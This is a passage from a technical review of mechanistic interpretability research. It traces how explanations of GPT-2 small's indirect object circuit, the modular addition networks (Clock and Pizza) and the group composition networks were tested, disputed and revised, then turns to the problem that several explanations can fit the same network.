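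To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. They let it attend only to the 5% of earlier words that the model was most inclined to predict at that point, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those words' probabilities. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's direct effect completely:

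share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left / change with nothing left)

The result was 76.9%, which changed the interpretation of the "negative name mover". It lowers the probability of the right name, but it also does this to other words in ordinary text. The hedging idea may still explain why such heads form, since removing head 10.7's direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

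Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair. Once the name movers are gone, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly enough to trigger suppression, so the negative heads stop suppressing it. This accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, but McDougall and colleagues could only partly explain how they detect the copying. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so at least this kind of self-repair doesn't depend on dropout.

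### A patch through a dormant route

If the S-inhibition heads send a position signal, a direction in the activations should carry it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for that direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They found one in the residual stream after layer 8, where the signal should be, and another inside layer 8's MLP, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP.

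They explain how this can happen with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and unit 2 is connected to the output but is always 0. With an input of 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 splits the difference of 4 in unit 1 equally between the two units. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the same effect as patching unit 3, but it works through unit 2, which the network never uses.

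An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has plenty of room for this. It turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. In the table, a fall of 100% means the two names have become equally likely on average.

| What was patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
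| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction gets most of its effect from a part that cannot influence the output alone, and patching the whole layer has no useful effect. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP layer random weights. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to patching a direction like the MLP one, which helps explain why ROME can change a fact in layers that don't store it.

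Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the search method, which members of their team had developed. They objected to calling these directions illusions and argued that the test would also classify unit 3 as an illusion, though it is the unit the network actually uses to compute its output. Removing the disconnected part of unit 3's direction and patching with what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, this calculation doesn't rescale the remaining direction to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires. With rescaling, it gives 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, so the rescaled test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already said that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, so the case for an illusion depends on GPT-2.

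The two teams mostly disagree about what counts as an effect in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2% of answers as finding no effect. Makelov and colleagues point out that several parts of the model can share a signal, and that three parts that each cut the logit difference by nearly half would easily flip the answer together.

Both teams found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and Wu and colleagues' direction changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time. They then looked for the signal in the individual heads of that layer. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, two of the original S-inhibition heads, mattered most. But patching any single head flipped no answers, patching those two together flipped less than 20%, and the full effect required patching all the heads in the layer. This is weaker evidence against the original account than it seems, because a head can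 contribute a lot without flipping a single answer, for example by cutting the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.

### What the faithfulness score depends on

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they ablate everything outside a circuit, including what value to insert and whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them. They compared seven studies, and no two made the same choices. Wang and colleagues defined their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. In such a test, each head in the circuit still receives the output of all the earlier ones, even through connections outside the circuit.

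The score also depends on which values are inserted. An average over three-name prompts still contains whatever those prompts share, such as the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the 26 heads at 0.96 with averages inserted and 0.64 with values from single three-name prompts, on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the test as well as the circuit.

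*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that should defeat the three-step algorithm, for example by inserting "Mary was happy" before the part in which John gives the drink. Both names then appear twice, so removing repeated names leaves no name.

| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Circuit / model |
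|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Wang and colleagues had already reported that GPT-2 small does worse on such prompts. The circuit should have failed completely on them, but it did better than the full model. The ablation helped the circuit by leaving the duplicate-detecting heads with input only from the second "John", which is always the wrong answer, so the circuit could only suppress "John". In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

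Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for these prompts. Both new circuits contained every head in the original, and their connections overlapped with the original's by 92% and 85%. The same heads therefore handle a wider range of sentences than Wang and colleagues studied, but "remove any name that appears twice" does not accurately describe what they do on the new prompts.

### Statistical tests and worst cases

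*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests and applied them to six circuits.

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- *Independence.* Once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model did.
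- *Minimality.* Removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one that the researchers had added at random.

Two circuits that programmers had built into a model by hand passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed only the minimality test, and two, including the indirect object circuit, passed none.

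These tests are very strict. A circuit with 87% of the model's logit difference will probably score below the model on most prompts, so it was almost inevitable that it would fail on equivalence. Its failure on minimality doesn't contradict the original result either, because the two papers used different criteria. Wang and colleagues counted a head if it mattered once other heads were removed, which is how the backup heads qualified. Shi and colleagues removed one connection at a time from an otherwise intact circuit. They also stress that the discovered circuits were far from random collections of parts.

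An average can also hide individual prompts on which a circuit behaves quite differently from the model. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the prompts on which this circuit and two others diverged most from the full model. Some of these prompts looked harmless. They argue that any safety measure that relies on a circuit would need a circuit more robust than these.

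### Circuits that don't make the model's mistakes

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked whether circuits reproduce both a model's correct answers and its errors. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A rule that always picks the unrepeated name would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time but reproduce none of its errors.

The researchers tested the original circuit and three circuits found by automated methods, replacing everything outside each circuit with average values. The four circuits matched the model's choice on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The original circuit, which has 26 heads, reproduced 15.2% of the errors. Errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can flip, but the circuits still matched the model less often on errors than on equally close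 correct answers. Using values from single prompts instead of averages raised the original circuit's agreement on errors to 40.6% and lowered its agreement on correct answers to 91.2%.

They then looked for what the circuit was missing and added 63 combinations of a head and a word position to the original 26 heads. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, until it lost as many correct answers as the expanded one, reproduced 20.4%.

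Many of the recovered errors depended on the object being given, which should not affect who receives it. In a prompt with "gave a bone to", for example, the researchers replaced what the added heads had read from "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". Such substitutions restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 recovered errors. About two thirds of those corrections disappeared when the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed. The added heads thus seem to cause many errors by changing the signal the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, which supports the roles Wang and colleagues gave both groups.

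### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

A month later, several of the same researchers questioned whether faithfulness can even rank circuits correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with their 963-connection version of the indirect object circuit and made many circuits of the same size by swapping some of its connections for others from outside it. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. On separate prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model when everything outside the circuit was set to values from other prompts.

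When faithfulness was also measured with values from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits scored better in 6.1% of pairs, compared with 24.7% when it was measured with averages. When the original circuit was compared with an altered one, the rates were 4.4% and 33.9%, respectively. Among circuits found by automated methods, the worse of two circuits scored better in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs across four methods and four tasks.

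Geng and colleagues blame the ablation for these wrong rankings. It gives the heads in a circuit inputs they would never get in the intact model, so a circuit can score well because it handles those inputs. To test this, they selected 100 of the wrong rankings from their experiments and restored some of the model's original signals, which reversed 96 of them.

Some of the reversals are trivial. In the 4.4% of comparisons, the average loss was 0.33 percentage points, or one answer in 300 (100 test prompts, each with three sets of replacement values). But when the replacement values were averages, the loss was 6.6 points, or about 20 answers. The researchers also judged "worse" with another ablation test, not by observing the intact model. GPT-2 small gets fewer than one in a hundred of these prompts wrong, so 100 prompts are too few to show whether a circuit reproduces its errors.

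### What stands

Later studies have supported the claim that these heads matter. Nainani and colleagues found all of them again with new kinds of prompt, and Wu and colleagues found some of them with their own method. But the number 26 has no special significance, because it depends on a cut-off and the position signal is spread more widely than the list suggests.

Later interventions support the proposed roles of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, and the position signal that connects them. Other work has since reinterpreted the negative heads as copy suppressors, and nobody has fully explained the backup heads. The claim about the three-step algorithm has been narrowed to sentences in which only one name is repeated. Even for those sentences, the algorithm always predicts the right name, so it can't explain the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues didn't claim that the circuit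 would generalise to other models, and their first look at GPT-2 medium suggested more complicated behaviour.

The circuit does not completely explain how GPT-2 small does the task. Wang and colleagues had reported this themselves, so the later failures don't overturn their claim. Zhang and colleagues have since identified some of the missing parts. The 87% score is harder to interpret now than in 2022, because other reasonable ways of ablating the same model give different scores for the same heads.

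## Rival explanations of small networks that do arithmetic

GPT-2 small has more than 100 million weights, and researchers understand few of them. Other networks, which learn a single arithmetic task, are so much smaller that researchers can inspect every weight and try every possible input. Researchers also already know the mathematics of the task. Even so, they have repeatedly revised their explanations of how these networks work, and two teams that studied the same kind of network on the same task described it in completely different ways.

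### The Clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 is 3. In general, the answer modulo n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network has a little over 200,000 weights, and there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. It trained on 30% of them. At first it memorised those answers, and only much later did it get the other questions right, a delay that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network solves new questions, and other researchers later named the method the Clock:

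1. The embedding turns each number a into a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is a whole number.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into the point for the sum, using cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching identity for the sine.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

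On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. Adding 10 and 5 means adding 300° and 150°, which gives 450°. That is one full turn plus 90°, so it points to 3. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score cos 30° ≈ 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, almost a full turn of 113. But if all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong answer scores only 1.4.

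The evidence for the Clock was unusually thorough. Step 3, fitted with the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with the fitted formula, the network's error on new questions fell by about 80%. They could read cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) from the MLP neurons at all five frequencies. Removing those frequencies left the network no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. They reported broadly similar results for other moduli and numbers of layers.

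### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to always give both numbers the same weight. The Clock algorithm has to multiply values from one number by values from the other. Ordinary attention can help with this because its weights depend on the input and multiply the information it moves, whereas fixed attention can only add the information from the two numbers.

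The network with fixed attention also put the numbers on circles, but it then used the midpoint between the two points, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. The network therefore has to double the angle and get rid of the sign. It can do both with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for its MLP neurons, which use a function called ReLU that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The score for an answer c is then approximately

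|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle rather than on its edge. Its formula is the Clock's with one extra factor, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the 12-hour clock, the right answers get these scores:

| Sum | Hours apart | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
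| 9 + 6 = 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

When the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. It answered 32.8% of questions correctly with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetry compares how an answer's score responds to a small change in the first number's embedding and to the same change in the second's. The responses are identical in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, but generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies them together. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs of numbers that are the same distance apart. It is low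 if the score depends mainly on that distance, as in the Pizza.

| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

"The Clock and the Pizza" isolated the three main circles in the network with fixed attention and compared the scores from each circle with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

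The 75% makes the Clock look like a fair approximation, but the two formulas overlap so much that a network can get a figure like this without using the Clock at all. The average of the extra factor is 2/π, and the average of its square is 1/2. If the scores followed the Pizza formula exactly, the best-fitting Clock formula would therefore still explain

(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 81%

of the variance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same 81% for simulated scores, and also for the reverse case, with the Pizza formula fitted to Clock scores. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported for their own network is more than a pure Pizza would allow, so their evidence for the Clock formula is still good.

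Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention between fixed and ordinary. Networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock as attention became more ordinary, and wider networks switched at a point closer to ordinary attention. Some networks may have used a mixture of the two. Because the Pizza came from a different architecture, it narrows the original claim about the Clock to certain architectures rather than refuting it.

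Neither algorithm explains every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of those networks for later.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks both follow an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

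A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the networks can't use the exact theorem. But each neuron's input follows a wave of one frequency, and the neuron is active only for numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. The network needs a handful of frequencies to narrow the possible answers to one, because a single frequency leaves many. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to clearly separate the right answer from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in trained networks. With a modulus of 66, which does have smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders.

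A later paper compares the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network of roads in the same order but differ in how they store the list of places to visit. On this view, both earlier papers were right about their own networks. But the shared description omits the details on which the Clock and the Pizza differ, so it can't predict, for example, which sums will be difficult for a network.

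Several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm in detail too, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation for each frequency, and the inputs, plotted in those dimensions, formed the filled disc that the Pizza predicts. They would have formed a circle if attention had already computed the sum, as Zhong and colleagues' version of the Clock requires.

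Their own measurements are less clear-cut. They trained hundreds of networks and used a statistical distance to compare the two kinds of transformer. When they compared the inputs at which neurons were most active, the distance between the two kinds was 0.03, while the most different pair of architectures in the study had a distance of 0.29. For gradient symmetry, the distance between the two kinds was 0.78, and the maximum for any pair was 1.35. They also found that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention already contain the wave for a + b that the Clock predicts, and they suggest that attention does a weak version of the multiplication.

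Part of the disagreement is about what "Clock" means. Zhong and colleagues' Clock multiplies in the attention layer, while Nanda and colleagues had earlier said that the attention and MLP layers compute the sum together, and had found it in the MLP neurons' activations. A disc at the input to those neurons is therefore a problem for Zhong and colleagues' definition, but much less of one for Nanda and colleagues'. The outputs alone can't show whether a network uses the Clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained modulo 31 had a distance irrelevance, which is calculated from the outputs, of 0.976 to 0.990, well into the Clock's range. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found high values in simple networks that received the two embeddings side by side, and the inputs to the neurons in those networks formed neither a circle nor a disc.

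In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier accounts of single neurons had not fully explained how neurons with one frequency each together produce a correct answer. They showed that in large enough two-layer networks, the neurons' frequencies and phases (the positions of their waves) become evenly spread, and proved that this lets the neurons jointly approximate a function that picks out the right answer.

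### Multiplication in the wrong coordinates

One team reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies instead of a few, which suggested that the task needed a different algorithm. Nguyen (2026) later found, in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, that this frequency pattern came from the order in which researchers had listed the numbers.

Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if one writes each number as a power. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are

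3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5, 3⁶ = 1

Numbers from 1 to 6 can be multiplied modulo 7 by writing them as powers of 3 and adding the exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the same as 12 − 7. A network can therefore multiply with a Clock whose numbers are in the order of their exponents (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5). Researchers who analyse it in the usual numerical order see a mixture of all frequencies. The claim based on the usual order counts as reinterpreted, like the one about Othello-GPT, where linear probes failed until researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours".

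### Shuffling five cards

Addition modulo n is one example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is S5, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. A network trained on S5 receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such a network using matrices. One can write a shuffle as a 5 × 5 grid, with a 1 in row j and column i if the card in position i moves to position j, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call any such translation of a group into matrices a representation. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network does the following, where ρ is a representation:

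1. Turn the two shuffles a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined shuffle.
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is highest when c = ab.

With the 5 × 5 grids, the trace is the number of cards that c and the right answer put in the same place, so the right answer scores 5 and an answer with two cards swapped scores 3. The Clock is a special case in which each matrix is a rotation and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c).

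The main network in the study used two representations. One is a four-dimensional version of the grids, which gives the same count minus one. The other is a single number, +1 for shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Together they accounted for nearly all of the input embeddings and 85% of the variance in the output scores. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the four-dimensional matrices for ab from the neurons. Removing that information raised the network's error from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. They found the same algorithm in networks trained on six other groups, but the set of representations varied between training runs.

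In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the experiment and looked at what each neuron receives just before ReLU. Almost every neuron received only a few distinct values from each shuffle. Shuffles that produced the same value belonged to the same coset, which in the simplest cases is the set of shuffles that move a particular card to a particular place.

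One of their examples is a neuron that helps to determine whether the card in position 5 ends up in position 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some middle position, and the second shuffle moves the card from one middle position to position 1. The card gets there only if these two middle positions are the same. The neuron adds one value from each shuffle:

| Middle position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
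|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the first shuffle moves the card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value if the second shuffle takes its card from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If both middle positions are 2, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If they are 4 and 2, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and the neuron's activity rules out the answers that put card 5 in position 1. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed for those cases. Together, the 25 combinations of a card and a final position identify the shuffle.

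Stander and colleagues concluded that the network composes shuffles by checking cosets instead of multiplying matrices. They wrote that the two teams had studied "the exact same model and setting" and that understanding why their interpretations differed had taken extensive effort.

### Why both accounts fitted

The 5 × 5 grids help show how both teams could find good evidence, since Stander and colleagues had described the individual entries of the same grid that Chughtai and colleagues had described as a whole. Each entry is 1 if the shuffle sends a particular card to a particular place, and 0 otherwise. The shuffles that send that card to that place form a coset, so comparing two grids entry by entry gives the same score as checking all 25 cosets.

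Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, worked out how the two accounts are connected in the trained networks. In the four-dimensional representation, every shuffle rearranges five evenly spaced vectors, one for each card. (For four cards, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron.) A neuron responds to where a shuffle sends one of these vectors. Its response depends on the shuffle's matrix, which fits the first account, and is the same for all shuffles that send the vector to the same place, which fits the second.

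They proved that a function of the shuffles has both properties if and only if it comes from such a set of vectors. Both teams' observations about single neurons were therefore correct, but neither team had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't shown how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues hadn't specified the values closely enough, because many choices of values cancel in the right cases but only some of those make a network accurate.

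The combined account also explains a puzzle in the original results. Networks learned one of S5's two four-dimensional representations far more often than the other, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to be about equally difficult. The smallest set of vectors has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the other. The network needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the common representation takes at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100. This is good evidence for the account, because nobody designed it to fit this result.

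McCracken and colleagues say that the coset paper refuted the claim that networks generally use representations. Wu and colleagues' analysis doesn't support this, because every network they examined had both properties. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that training drives each neuron towards a single representation that cannot be split into smaller ones. The proof is for neurons that square their input, but the networks in the dispute used ReLU. Both accounts count as reinterpreted, because the patterns they described were real but turned out to be parts of a different mechanism.

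### Turning an explanation into a proof

Stander and colleagues had tested their coset account with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that they knew the account could not describe, and the results still favored the account. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, a compact proof, which uses an explanation to derive a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

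The simplest way to guarantee an accuracy is to try every input. For S5 this means 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of shuffles, each with 120 possible answers. A good explanation should make most of that work unnecessary. The proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
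3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

Suppose the margin is 10 on every input. If the real scores can shift the comparison by at most 6 on some input, the network still gives the right answer there. If they can shift it by 12, the network may still be right, but the proof can't count that input as correct. A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because step 3 uses the real weights.

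The combined account saves time in step 2. In the idealised network, a possible answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so the margin is the same for every pair of input shuffles and checking one pair is enough. In step 3, calculating the limit for all pairs together also takes less computation than running the network on each pair.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and calculated three guarantees for each.

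| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account alone | 0% | Not given |

Using the combined account to guarantee a network's accuracy was about three times as fast as trying every input, and the account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues report that they could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

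A guaranteed minimum accuracy of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, as the researchers point out. Someone has to translate the explanation into calculations, and one cautious choice in doing so can reduce the guarantee to zero. For the coset account, the idealised networks did have positive margins, but the upper limits on how much the real network could differ from them were much larger than those margins. A better translation might give a guarantee above zero.

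The zeros for their own account were more informative, because many of the networks that scored zero departed from the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all the neurons in a group was not, and in others, some of the required pairs of vectors had no neuron. All of these networks still had both properties that the earlier teams had described, so testing either earlier account would not have revealed the difference. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

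Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks, even though each has a single hidden layer and answers every question correctly. They also note that trying every input is impossible for any realistic model, so a proof for a language model would have to reduce the work by far more than a factor of three. Even a tight guarantee would not rule out other explanations, since a different description of the same weights might give an equally short proof.

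## When several explanations fit equally well

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence could distinguish it from the alternatives. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. When several explanations of a network pass every test, either there isn't enough evidence to choose between them, or the network does the same thing in several ways.

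### Two gates and a lamp

A hypothetical sealed box contains two switches, two identical logic gates and a lamp. Both switches feed both gates, and the lamp lights if either gate is on.

Suppose two switches control a lamp through logic gates. A researcher finds that the lamp is off when both switches are off and on when both are on. The gates could be AND gates, which need both switches on, or OR gates, which need only one. When several descriptions fit the data, as here, the problem is called underspecification. Turning on just one switch would show which kind of gates they are.

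Suppose the lamp stays dark with only one switch on, so both gates are AND gates. If the researcher removes either gate and leaves the other in place, the lamp still works. This is overdetermination, because each of the two pathways is enough. Removing the gates one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. A circuit containing either gate alone reproduces the box perfectly. Both gates are real mechanisms, so no further measurement can single one out.

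More evidence can cure underspecification. With overdetermination, the researcher has to stop looking for a single pathway and report them all.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

Neuroscientists met this problem in the nerve cells that control a lobster's stomach. Three types of neuron there fire in a fixed order, over and over, in a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the parts of this circuit must be tuned. They simulated a simplified version with three model neurons and seven synapses, the connections between neurons. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from absent to overwhelming, and used five or six versions of each neuron, which makes

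5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 4 million of these circuits fired in the right order. The researchers then compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst. They found 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the original total) within the normal range on every measurement. These included every combination of neurons. Matching the rhythm also put almost no limit on six of the seven synapses, which each took every strength from absent to the maximum. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters.

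Stricter criteria narrowed the possibilities surprisingly little. For each of three of the working circuits, Prinz and colleagues looked for others that differed from it by less than 10% on every measurement. They found between 207 and 633 matches for each, and most synapses still varied in strength over the whole range.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* reports that recordings from animals have since supported the main conclusion, showing that individuals have the same rhythm despite differences in structure.

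Each animal still has one particular set of synapses, so this is underspecification, which other experiments can reduce. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes how circuits with the same normal rhythm break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. Some other disturbances change only part of the rhythm and can reveal how the circuits differ.

### 45,000 explanations of one small network

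In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then counted the explanations of the network, searching for them in the two ways that interpretability researchers commonly use.

The first way is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, which they could often do in several ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1.2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.3 count as "on", but an AND gate if the threshold is 0.8. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that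 were consistent from layer to layer, for a total of 45,543.

The second way is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 combinations of simpler gates that compute XOR and tested two of them. Both matched the network perfectly, and between them they could be mapped onto it in 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

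These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one spare connection count as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model has far more to learn. But scale alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, just the last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

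### Matching any algorithm to any network

The second method relies on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested it on the name task from the indirect object circuit. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The test has four steps:

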